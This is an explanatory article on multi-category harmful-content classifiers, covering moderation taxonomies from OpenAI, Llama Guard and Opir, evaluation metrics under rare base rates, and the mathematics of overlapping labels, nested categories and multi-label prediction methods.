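# Detecting Several Kinds of Harmful Text at Once: Taxonomies, Active Learning and Overlapping Categories

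## What a multi-category moderation classifier does

A multi-category moderation classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer for each of several kinds of harm. The usual categories are sexual content, violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, and some systems add others, such as instructions for committing crimes. A document called a taxonomy lists the categories, defines them and gives rules for borderline cases. Because a text may belong to several categories or to none, the task is called multi-label classification.

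Online platforms run such classifiers over what their users post. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions that eight very large platforms reported under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. Automatic enforcement also includes simpler tools, such as matching uploads against known images, so the classifiers' share is smaller. According to the European Commission, the same law requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation.

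AI developers, the other large group of users, check what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of these safeguards, calls the two checks input moderation and output moderation and applies the same 11 harm categories to both.

### From a text to a decision

Suppose someone posts, "Northlanders are all liars, and the next one who moves onto our street will get hurt," where Northlander is an invented nationality. The platform's classifier gives the post a score between 0 and 1 for every category. The scores might be 0.94 for hate, 0.83 for hate with threats, 0.90 for harassment, 0.78 for harassment with threats, 0.41 for violence, and less than 0.01 each for sexual content and self-harm. They add up to more than 1 because the model scores each category separately. The classifier flags a text in every category where the score is above that category's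 threshold. If every threshold is 0.5, it flags this post in the first four categories but not for violence.

Much of that result follows from how the categories are defined. OpenAI's guide for developers defines hate as content that expresses, incites or promotes hate on grounds such as race, religion or nationality, and harassment as harassing language towards any target. The post about Northlanders fits both definitions. If it were about chess players instead, it would still be harassment but not hate. Hate with threats is a subcategory of hate, so any text that belongs to it also belongs to hate. Whether the post counts as violence is less clear. The guide defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and two careful readers could disagree over whether a vague "will get hurt" depicts any of these. Uncertainty over which of two similar categories a text belongs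 to is called boundary ambiguity.

OpenAI's *Create moderation*, the reference page for the company's free moderation service, shows a sample response for one input that combines text and an image. Four of the 13 categories are positive: harassment (0.82), threatening harassment (0.80), violence (above 0.99) and graphic violence (0.84). Hate scored below 0.01. The response also includes a single overall value, "flagged", which OpenAI's *Moderations* defines as positive if any category is positive.

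The platform then decides what to do, such as removing the post, sending it to a human reviewer or acting against the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. A chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing. OpenAI also keeps upgrading the underlying model, so rules tuned to particular scores may need adjusting later.

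### How developers build one

The best-documented system of this type is the one OpenAI described in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) explains its taxonomy, how the team audited labels and chose texts to label, and which attempted improvements made the model worse. The team released a labelled dataset of public and model-generated text but withheld the test set drawn from OpenAI's own traffic, for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders can repeat only some of the measurements.

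Development runs in a loop that starts with the taxonomy. OpenAI's taxonomy had eight labels, five for top-level categories and three for severe subcategories. Annotators then read texts and mark which labels apply. OpenAI gave its annotators written instructions, and the researchers made the instructions more concrete after regular meetings about ambiguous cases and about texts on which annotators and internal auditors disagreed. Some categories had hardly any public examples, so the team used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to generate the first batch.

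The developers then take a language model already trained on a large body of general text and adjust it until its scores match the labels. The OpenAI model had eight small output networks, one for each label, on top of a shared core. Markov and colleagues found that this avoided interference between categories better than a single output network producing all eight scores.

Once trained, the model scores a large random sample of production traffic, the real texts that a deployed system processes. The developers use those scores to choose which texts people should label next, a technique called active learning. Before a release, they also probe the model for errors. They remove words from a text to see which ones most affect the score, and they manually try to provoke wrong answers. They use what they learn to update the training data, then repeat the process.

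A weakness at one stage affects the others. Markov and colleagues report that imprecise instructions make annotators rely on their own judgement, and that the model learns poorly from the inconsistent labels that result. A model that does badly on production traffic is also less useful for choosing the next texts to label. OpenAI has kept the basic design. According to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the training data for its present moderation model came from a continuous loop of de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic data.

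### Measuring how well it works

For any one category, a classifier can go wrong in two ways: it can flag a harmless text or miss a harmful one. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of truly harmful texts that the classifier flags. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean stays low when either number is low, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

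Using several categories also requires choosing how to combine their results. The table shows an invented example of a classifier run on 1,000 posts.

| Category | Truly harmful | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Violence | 40 | 36 | 12 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Hate with threats | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
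| All decisions pooled | 145 | 117 | 35 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.81 | **0.79** (micro-F1) |
| Mean of the three F1 scores | | | | | | | **0.61** (macro-F1) |

Micro-F1 pools the decisions from all categories before calculating F1, so common categories dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual categories, so a category with five examples counts as much as one with a hundred. If the classifier had missed all five hateful threats instead of four, micro-F1 would fall from 0.79 to 0.78, while macro-F1 would fall from 0.61 to 0.54. A developer who reports only micro-F1 can therefore miss that a system is useless for the rarest category, which is often the most serious. However, when a category has only five examples, one lucky or unlucky decision can change macro-F1 considerably.

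All of these figures depend on the thresholds the developer sets. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but usually flags more harmless ones too, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. An AUPRC of 1 means that every harmful text scored higher than every harmless one. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate, the share of all texts that truly belong to the category. An AUPRC of 0.2 is therefore worse than random scoring if half the texts in the test set are harmful, but very good if only 1 in 5,000 is.

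That makes published figures easy to misread. OpenAI reports an AUPRC of 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for hate with threats for its current model. Both figures come from a test set of public data, and a developer can't use them to predict precision on live traffic, where hateful threats may be much rarer.

### Why rarity matters

Some kinds of harmful text can be rare. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% included self-harm content and 0.017%, or about one in 5,900, included hateful content with threats.

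Imagine a classifier for hateful threats that looks excellent on paper. Its recall is 99%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, is 1%. Run it over a million prompts at OpenAI's 2022 base rate:

- 170 prompts contain a hateful threat, and the classifier flags about 168 of them.
- 999,830 prompts do not, and the classifier flags 1% of those, about 9,998.
- Precision is 168 ÷ (168 + 9,998), or about 1.7%.

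For every real threat, a reviewer would open some 59 harmless prompts. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision is low. The same classifier would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the texts were threats, so a classifier can do well on a balanced benchmark and still raise many false alarms in use. To raise precision even to 50% on the real traffic, at the same recall, the developer would have to cut false positives from one in 100 harmless prompts to about one in 6,000.

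Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.983% accurate on this traffic, compared with 99% for the classifier above. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators, whose agreement with the auditors could look arbitrarily high because nearly every text was harmless.

Rarity also makes training data hard to collect. At that base rate, someone would have to read nearly 590,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 hateful threats.

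More recent figures are similarly small. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The 0.05% is not directly comparable with the 0.04% from 2022, because the company was counting different things in different products. OpenAI also warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported rate significantly.

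An operator can make the same mistakes sound common or rare, depending on what it compares them with. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts the company's wrongful removals at about one in ten of all removals, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items people produced. The first figure corresponds to a precision of around 90%, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook at the end of June 2026. These figures are much better than 1.7%, but they cover Meta's enforcement as a whole, not a single classifier for a single rare harm.

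### How the technology developed

Most early detectors dealt with one kind of harm, such as hate speech, abuse or "toxicity". Perspective API, a widely used service from Google's Jigsaw unit, defined toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. It later added scores for threats, insults and other things, but it remained a tool for online comments and had no category for self-harm. Multi-category classifiers, such as OpenAI's 2022 classifier, covered a wider range of harms.

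Developers later trained language models, called guard models, to judge whether a prompt or a response is harmful. Meta's Llama Guard models are the best known. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes several others, including WildGuard, a single model that detects malicious requests, harmful responses and refusals.

The newest type is the policy-reading model, which receives the written rules along with each text and applies them without retraining. *CoPE* (2025) presents one with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run locally without a high-end graphics processor. The version documented in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* outputs a single digit, 1 if any label in the policy applies and 0 if none does. A platform that wants separate answers for hate and for violence therefore has to run it with separate policies. In October 2026, the company Musubi announced a model that applies a plain-English policy in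 under 50 milliseconds (Сизов, 2026).

The older designs are still in use. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a compact classifier that covers 14 harm categories in a single pass. McKay reports in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that when OpenAI released its own policy-reading models, gpt-oss-safeguard, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on large datasets can still do better.

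### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study how these systems handle rare and overlapping harms in several ways. Mathematical analysis can prove what follows when categories overlap in a given way, but not how often that overlap occurs in real texts. Comparing written taxonomies reveals conflicts between definitions, but labelling studies are needed to find out whether people apply the definitions as written. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time to identify causes, usually for one model and one dataset. Benchmark tests run many models on the same texts, but the benchmark's designer chooses the mix of texts. Only observation of deployed systems covers live traffic, and the operators mostly decide what to publish about it.

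## What mathematical analysis says about overlapping categories

Categories of harm can overlap in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy: one category can be a subset of another, the same text can contain two kinds of harm, or readers can be unsure which of two labels fits.

### Three kinds of overlap

Hate with threats is a nested category within hate, so an output rule should require the system to flag hate whenever it flags hate with threats.

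Co-occurring harms are distinct harms in the same text. "Northlanders are all thieves, and you, Sam, had better watch your back" attacks a nationality and threatens one person. Neither harm implies the other, so a rule linking the two labels would be wrong, but the classifier must be able to assign both.

Boundary ambiguity is a separate problem, in which readers disagree about which category a harm belongs to. "Someone should teach those chess players a lesson" may contain only one harm, but some readers would call it harassment and others violence. Redesigning the classifier's outputs doesn't settle that disagreement. Developers usually need to sharpen the definitions, add a worked example to the annotators' instructions, or merge the two categories. Markov and colleagues tried to make their categories as mutually exclusive as possible for this reason, although a single post can still contain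 two harms however sharp the definitions are. Where readers will continue to disagree, a developer can train the model to reproduce the split in their answers. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, propose methods for doing this by bringing a language model's label probabilities closer to the distribution of annotators' answers.

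With K categories, the correct answer for a text is a label vector y = (y₁, …, y_K) ∈ {0,1}^K, where each entry is 1 if the text belongs to that category and 0 if it does not. There are 2^K such vectors, which means 256 for OpenAI's eight labels of 2022 and 8,192 for the 13 categories of its present service. Some of the 256 are not permitted, because three of the eight labels were subcategories, and a text in a subcategory must also be in its parent category. Each subcategory and its parent therefore have three permitted states (neither, parent only, both) instead of four, which leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 permitted vectors.

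Separate scores for each category do not always show how the categories overlap. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two labels and two inputs. For the first input, both labels apply or neither does, with equal probability. For the second, exactly one label applies, and either label is equally likely. Each label has a probability of 0.5 for both inputs. A text that scores 0.5 for harassment and 0.5 for violence might therefore contain both harms, neither, or a single harm that some readers call harassment and others call violence.

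### Why a softmax makes harms compete

A neural network first computes an unrestricted number a_k for each category, and a higher number means stronger evidence. Two functions are in common use for turning these numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

softmax: p_k = e^(a_k) ÷ (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_K))

sigmoid: p_k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a_k))

Softmax scores always add up to 1, which suits a question with exactly one right answer. With harm categories, one score can rise only if others fall, and two equally clear harms get at most 0.5 each. The developer also has to add a "none of these" option, because otherwise the harm scores would add up to 1 even for harmless text. A sigmoid calculates each category's score from that category's number alone, so any combination of scores is possible.

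The earlier post that called Northlanders liars and threatened the next one to move in had sigmoid scores of 0.94 for hate, 0.90 for harassment and 0.41 for violence. Putting the same underlying numbers for the five top-level categories through a softmax instead gives 0.62 for hate, 0.35 for harassment and 0.03 for violence. With a threshold of 0.5, the post is no longer flagged for harassment. If the post were about chess players, so that the sigmoid score for hate dropped to 0.05 and the other numbers stayed the same, the softmax score for harassment would rise from 0.35 to 0.92. The post would be just as harassing as before, and its sigmoid score for harassment would still be 0.90.

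The same competition affects training. *sigmoidF1* (2021) describes two standard ways of turning a multi-label task into simpler ones. "One-versus-all" adds up K separate yes-or-no losses, where a loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. "Pick-all-labels" adds up one multi-class loss for each label that applies, typically with a softmax. If two labels apply, with scores p₁ and p₂, the pick-all-labels loss is −ln p₁ − ln p₂. However obvious the two harms are, this loss can't fall below 1.39, its value when both scores are 0.5. With yes-or-no losses, both scores can approach 1 and the loss can approach zero.

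A cruder shortcut is to keep one of a text's correct labels at random and discard the rest. *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification* (2018) proves that this can change how the labels rank by probability, though it preserves the ranking if the labels are independent of each other given the text. Suppose there is a 55% chance that a text is both hateful and harassing, and a 45% chance that it is only violent. Picking one label at random gives 27.5% for hate, 27.5% for harassment and 45% for violence, so violence ranks first even though it is the least likely of the three.

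Some recent designs still use a softmax. *Koa-decision* (2026) trains its softmax to spread the total over all the labels that apply, which gives every score in a single step. However, if the training target divides the total equally, a text that certainly contains two harms should score 0.5 for each, the same as a text that has an even chance of containing one or the other. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), a family of moderation models, uses sigmoids for the harm categories and a softmax for the choice between "safe" and "unsafe", where only one answer can be right.

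Guard models that write their answer as text have a related problem, because a language model normally chooses each token from a softmax over its whole vocabulary. Ma and colleagues examined these distributions and found that models tend to suppress all labels but one at each step. Fine-tuning strengthened this tendency. Larger models concentrated their probability more heavily but ranked the labels better.

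### The best prediction depends on the loss

Even when a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the best labels to predict depend on how the developer counts mistakes. Hamming loss is the share of individual labels that are wrong, so per-label accuracy is 1 minus the Hamming loss. Subset 0/1 loss is 0 if every label for a text is right and 1 otherwise, so its average across texts is 1 minus exact-match accuracy.

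Dembczyński and colleagues prove that minimising Hamming loss and minimising subset 0/1 loss require different predictions. To minimise Hamming loss, a classifier should include every label whose own probability is above 0.5. To minimise subset 0/1 loss, it should choose the most probable combination of labels.

Suppose ten annotators read "Somebody should teach the Northlanders a lesson." Four mark nothing, three mark hate only, and three mark both hate and violence. If these proportions are the true probabilities, they give this table, whose numbers come from an abstract example in Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains*:

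| | No violence | Violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hate | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Hate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The expected results of the four possible predictions are:

| Prediction (hate, violence) | Hate label right | Violence label right | Per-label accuracy | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | **0.40** |
| (1,0) | 0.6 | 0.7 | **0.65** | 0.30 |
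| (1,1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| (0,1) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Flagging the text for hate gives higher per-label accuracy, but letting it through gives higher exact-match accuracy. This is awkward for a moderator because six of the ten annotators found the text harmful. Their votes are split between two label vectors, each with fewer votes than the empty vector.

The best answer changes again if missing a harm counts as three times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy is then to flag every category with a probability above 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25, which means flagging both hate and violence. A developer can apply such weights by setting a threshold for each category, without knowing how the labels depend on each other.

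The best prediction for per-label accuracy is often also the best for exact-match accuracy. Dembczyński and colleagues show that the two are the same if the labels are independent given the text, or if one combination of labels has a probability of at least 0.5, as in most easy cases. In the worst cases, the best prediction for per-label accuracy can fall almost 50 percentage points short of the best possible exact-match accuracy. With eight labels, the best prediction for exact match can fall almost 60 points short of the best possible per-label accuracy.

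Exact match is also a harsh measure because it requires every category decision to be right. If a classifier makes eight independent decisions, each 90% accurate, it gets all eight right only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. With 13 categories, that falls to 25%. Reaching 90% exact match on eight categories would require 98.7% accuracy on each. OpenAI used exact match to test gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once, so those scores can be low even if most individual decisions are right. False positives accumulate across categories in the same way if a flag in any one category flags the text.

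Errors on different labels are not independent in practice, because a confusing text tends to cause several at once. Without assuming independence, Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the exact-match error lies between the Hamming loss (the average error rate per label) and K times the Hamming loss, where K is the number of labels. With eight labels and 90% per-label accuracy, exact-match accuracy could be anything from 20% to 90%.

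Like plain accuracy, both measures can give a high score to a classifier that flags nothing when most texts are harmless. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) points out that predicting no labels at all usually scores well on Hamming loss and is often hard to beat. On the random sample of production traffic that Markov and colleagues labelled, predicting no labels would also have had an exact-match accuracy of about 97%.

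### Three ways to predict a set of labels

Binary relevance is the simplest method. The developer trains one yes-or-no classifier for each of the K categories and runs them all on the text, so the computation grows in proportion to K. Because each classifier estimates only its own category's probability, the method suits per-label accuracy but can miss the most probable combination of labels.

A classifier chain also has K classifiers, but they run in order. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019), in *Classifier Chains*, describe the procedure:

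1. The first classifier sees the text and decides on the first label.
2. The second sees the text and the first decision, and decides on the second label.
3. Each later classifier sees the text and all the decisions before it.

This "greedy" version also takes only K decisions, but an early mistake can cause later ones, and the result can depend on the order of the categories. In the example above, a chain that starts with hate predicts hate, because its probability is 0.6. Given hate, the probability of violence is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, which is a tie, so the chain ends at (1,0) or (1,1), each with a probability of 0.3. A chain that starts with violence predicts no violence. Given no violence, the probability of hate is 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43, so the chain predicts no hate and ends at (0,0), the most probable vector.

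Trying every order is seldom practical, since eight labels can be arranged in 40,320 ways, and it would not solve the problem. According to *An Analysis of Chaining in Multi-Label Classification*, by Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier, no order guarantees that a greedy chain finds the best vector, and in the worst case with eight labels the chain loses nearly 50 percentage points of exact-match accuracy.

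If the classifiers return probabilities instead of decisions, the developer can multiply them along every path and be certain of finding the most probable vector. This requires checking 2^K paths for K labels, which Dembczyński and colleagues consider unmanageable beyond 12 to 15 labels. They also offer a faster search that first explores only the branches whose probability is above a chosen minimum. With eight labels, if the most probable vector has a probability above 0.25, this search finds it in fewer than 32 steps instead of checking 256 paths.

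Label powerset treats each whole vector as a single class. "Hate only" is one class, "hate and violence" is another, and "nothing" is a third. A softmax is appropriate because exactly one vector is correct. The method directly targets exact match, but each class needs training examples, and the number of classes can double with every added category. Opir's taxonomy has 996 labels, so the number of possible combinations has 300 digits. Most implementations ignore combinations that never occur in the training data, which in effect gives them a probability of zero. This is a serious drawback for moderation, because a single rare harm may have few examples and a combination of two rare harms may have none.

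| Method | What the developer trains | Work per text | K = 8 | K = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary relevance | K classifiers | K decisions | 8 | 13 |
| Classifier chain, greedy | K classifiers | K decisions in sequence | 8 | 13 |
| Classifier chain, full search | K classifiers | 2^K paths | 256 | 8,192 |
| Label powerset | One classifier with up to 2^K classes | Up to 2^K scores | 256 | 8,192 |

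Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on the data. Dembczyński and colleagues compared the methods on four public datasets, none of them about moderation. On a dataset of yeast genes with 14 possible functions, label powerset raised exact-match accuracy from 15.9% to 24.9% compared with binary relevance, while per-label accuracy fell from 80.2% to 79.0%. On a dataset of short medical texts with 45 possible codes, one version of the classifier chain was best on both measures, getting 98.8% of individual labels right but the full set of labels right for only 62.3% of the texts.

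For moderation, there are two reasons to expect less from the more complex methods. First, an earlier label in a chain mainly helps a simple classifier, by giving it an extra feature. Read and colleagues note that stronger classifiers make many of these links redundant, and a large pretrained language model is a strong classifier. Second, Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, studied what a certain family of classifiers can learn from limited data, without assuming that the probabilities are known. Their upper limit on the exact-match error grew at most in proportion to the number of labels when they trained label by label, and only with the square root of that number when they trained directly for exact match. This difference is substantial with 996 categories but small with only a few, such as eight. The small difference with few labels helps explain why training label by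 label often does as well or better on exact match in practice.

A correlation between two categories is not in itself a reason to link them. Hate and harassment may often appear together across a platform, yet once a classifier has read a particular text, knowing whether it is hateful may not help predict whether it is harassment. Dembczyński and colleagues call dependence across all texts marginal and dependence that remains once the text is known conditional, and show that either can exist without the other. Finding the most probable combination of labels requires knowing the conditional dependence. Marginal dependence can still help a model learn, because it can use examples of one category to learn about a similar one.

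### OpenAI's eight output heads

OpenAI's 2022 classifier, which has eight small output networks on a shared core, is essentially binary relevance. These networks, called heads, replace the final layer of a pretrained GPT model. Each has the shape [d_model, 256, 1]. It takes the d_model numbers that represent the text in the core, turns them into 256 intermediate values, and combines those into one score for its category. One pass through the large core therefore produces all eight scores, with little more computation than a single score would need.

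Markov and colleagues report that, besides reducing interference between categories, the design needed fewer parameters than a single output network with eight outputs. The difference could come from the final layer. Eight heads with 256 intermediate values each have 2,048 in total, and each value feeds one output, so the layer needs 2,048 weights. A single network with the same 2,048 intermediate values, each feeding all eight outputs, would need 16,384 weights in that layer.

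Those extra connections could plausibly also cause interference. In a single network, training examples of a common category adjust intermediate values that a rare category depends on. Sexual content was about 50 times as common as hateful threats in OpenAI's random sample, so the few examples of hateful threats would do little to reverse those adjustments. With separate heads, only the shared core receives conflicting adjustments. However, the paper gives no figures for the comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown, and the benefit may not carry over to other models.

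Sharing the core also lets labels that follow similar patterns pool their examples, which works like having a larger dataset but adds some bias if the patterns are not identical. Hateful threats stand to gain from this because they have few examples of their own but much in common with other hate.

### Keeping nested scores consistent

Nothing in this design makes the heads respect the hierarchy. A text could score 0.46 for hate and 0.55 for hate with threats. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, the system would flag it as a hateful threat but not as hate, which is impossible by definition. The rule that the scores break follows from the product rule of probability:

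P(hate with threats) = P(hate) × P(threats, given hate)

The last factor is at most 1, so the subcategory can never be more probable than its parent.

A developer can build this rule into the model by training the subcategory's head only on texts that annotators have marked as hate, so that it estimates the last factor, and then multiplying that estimate by the score for hate. If hate scores 0.60 and the head estimates that half of such texts contain threats, hate with threats scores 0.30. Another option is a softmax over three states: no hate, hate without threats, and hate with threats. Only one of these can be true of a text, so it does no harm that raising one score lowers the others. The score for hate is the sum of the last two.

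Correcting the scores afterwards is easier but requires choosing which score to change. In the example above, raising the parent's score to match the subcategory's gives 0.55 for both, and the system flags both. Lowering the subcategory's score to match the parent's gives 0.46 for both, and the system flags neither. Raising the parent's score catches more harmful texts but causes more false alarms than lowering the subcategory's.

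Consistent scores can still lead to inconsistent flags if the thresholds differ. Suppose a platform sets a threshold of 0.5 for hate but only 0.2 for hateful threats, because missing a threat is worse. The platform would flag a text that scores 0.45 for hate and 0.30 for hateful threats as a hateful threat but not as hate. The simplest solution is to flag the parent category whenever the platform flags the subcategory.

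Some of these rules link categories in different branches of the taxonomy. OpenAI's 2022 definition of hateful threats included hateful calls for violence, and its definition of violence included threats and support for violence. A hateful call for violence therefore belonged to both hate and violence, which were separate top-level categories. Developers can find such links only by reading the definitions.

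Consistency makes the output easier to understand but does not necessarily make it more accurate. Read and colleagues observe that people usually design hierarchies to help human readers rather than to improve a classifier's performance, and that chain-based methods can achieve top results without using the hierarchy.

### Where the categories ought to lie

All these results take the correct label vector, or the probability of each vector, as given. In the example of the ten annotators, suppose the platform adds a rule that "teach them a lesson" counts as violence, and the three who had marked only hate now mark violence too. The probabilities become 0.4 for (0,0) and 0.6 for (1,1), and flagging the text for hate and violence is best under both measures. No calculation can show whether the new rule is better than the old one, because that depends on which harms the platform wants to prevent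 and which speech it wants to protect. Markov and colleagues describe such decisions as normative and subjective. In their taxonomy, "I will kill you" counts as violence, but they acknowledge that it may be acceptable in fiction.

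## How written taxonomies divide up harm

A classifier can only report the harms that its taxonomy lists. Comparing taxonomies shows which harms they leave out, where their definitions conflict and which texts would get different labels in different systems. A trained model's behaviour has to be tested separately, because the model learns from labelled examples and may flag more or less than the written definition covers.

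### OpenAI's severity levels of 2022

Markov and colleagues published a taxonomy with five top-level categories, three of which have numbered levels. A higher number means a more serious violation, and 0 means the text is not a violation.

| Category | Violations | Not violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (S): explicit or implicit sexual behaviour | S3: involves minors; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: erotic content without illegal acts | S0: non-erotic or contextual content, such as sex education |
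| Hate (H): threats, insults or other abuse of a group, or its members, because of group identity | H2: threats or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group; H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary |
| Violence (V): depiction of or support for physical violence | V2: extremely graphic violence; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depictions in context |
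| Self-harm (SH) | Graphic description of or support for self-harm | No separate level |
| Harassment (HR) | Content that may be used to torment or annoy individuals, or that makes harassment more likely | No separate level |

The 0 levels specify how to label harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. "Three Northlander families live on our street" is H0.a, and a news report that quotes an insult against Northlanders in order to criticise it is H0.b. Without these levels, each annotator would have to decide whether mentioning a group or repeating an insult is enough to count as hate. Other boundaries follow local standards. The line between S1 and S2, for example, roughly follows US law.

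The classifier has eight outputs, one for each of the five top-level categories and one each for S3, H2 and V2, the most severe level of each divided category. Markov and colleagues don't explain why they chose only eight. They say they use severity levels because a call to kill the members of a group can have different consequences from a claim that they are dishonest, and because subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement among annotators.

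The eight outputs also preserve every distinction between violations except the one between S1 and S2. If the classifier flags a text for hate but not for H2, the text must be H1, and the same reasoning separates V1 from V2. The 0 levels need no separate outputs because they lead to the same result as any other harmless text.

### OpenAI's current categories

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's current service, lists 13 categories. Eight correspond to the 2022 outputs. The five additions are threatening harassment, two subcategories of self-harm, a new category for illicit acts, and a subcategory for violent illicit acts.

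| Category | What it covers | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | Threatening: also includes violence or serious harm |
| Hate | Hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste | Threatening: also includes violence or serious harm towards the group |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | Violent: also refers to violence or getting a weapon |
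| Self-harm | Promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Intent: the speaker is self-harming or intends to; Instructions: encourages self-harm or explains how to do it |
| Sexual | Meant to arouse, or promotes sexual services; excludes sex education and wellness | Minors: includes someone under 18 |
| Violence | Depicts death, violence or physical injury | Graphic: does so in graphic detail |

Some of the old categories have also changed. The 2022 definition of violence explicitly included threats and excluded neutral depictions. The current definition covers depictions with no exception for context and doesn't mention threats. OpenAI's example of a flagged input is a frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence. The current definition of hate speech no longer has an exception for quoted hate speech, although the exception for sex education remains in the sexual content category.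 OpenAI's annotators may still follow longer instructions that contain the missing exceptions, but developers can't tell from the guide whether they do.

Label names such as "hate/threatening" and "self-harm/intent" suggest that every subcategory is a subset of its parent, and the definitions guarantee this for five of the six parents. Self-harm is the exception, because a person can state an intention to self-harm without promoting, encouraging or depicting it. Always flagging the parent along with the subcategory would give such a statement a self-harm label that the definition doesn't require.

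Dividing categories further may also make them harder to detect. When OpenAI tested the current model on public data in September 2024, every subcategory had a lower AUPRC than its parent. The gap was widest between harassment (0.832) and threatening harassment (0.637). Part of the difference could reflect the subcategories' lower base rates.

### Llama Guard's hazards and Opir's tree

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, organised its taxonomy around the hazards that an AI system's answers might create. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* sets out 13 hazard categories, seven of which had tests at that point. *AILuminate*, the version 1.0 benchmark, has 12:

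- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- hate, sexual content and defamation
- privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice, which includes advice about elections

Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a separate category for elections. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model's 14 categories are 13 MLCommons hazards plus the abuse of code interpreters, tools that let a chatbot run programs. Its category codes are easy to confuse with OpenAI's because S3 meant sexual content involving minors in OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy but means sex crimes in Llama Guard 3.

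More fundamentally, the definitions differ in whether depicting harm is enough for text to count. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) reproduces the Llama Guard definitions, several of which cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" a crime. A murder scene in a novel depicts violence, so it fits OpenAI's current definition, but it belongs under Llama Guard's violent crimes only if it also encourages or helps someone to commit one. Llama Guard has no category for harassment, while OpenAI has none for defamation, privacy or intellectual property.

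Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that Llama Guard can return several violated categories for one text. Developers can also replace the category descriptions in the prompt, so two companies running the same model may define S10, the code for hate, differently.

Opir's 996 labels form a tree, with 16 top-level categories, 126 mid-level categories and 854 leaves at the bottom of the tree. The branches vary greatly in size. Biological, medical and environmental harm has 177 leaves, and privacy and intellectual property has 129, which together make up 36% of all leaves. Self-harm and sexual content have 30 each.

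Like OpenAI's 0 levels, one branch of Opir's taxonomy is for safe content, such as replies that oppose hate speech or advice on defending a computer network. Stepanov and Smechov included such examples in training to reduce false alarms. But Opir's most accurate model scored only 50% when it categorised the largest part of OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 73% for GLiGuard. Stepanov and Smechov attribute this partly to their taxonomy placing such prompts in broad benign categories. A model can therefore score poorly because its taxonomy doesn't match the benchmark's, as well as because it misunderstands the text.

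### One threat, four sets of labels

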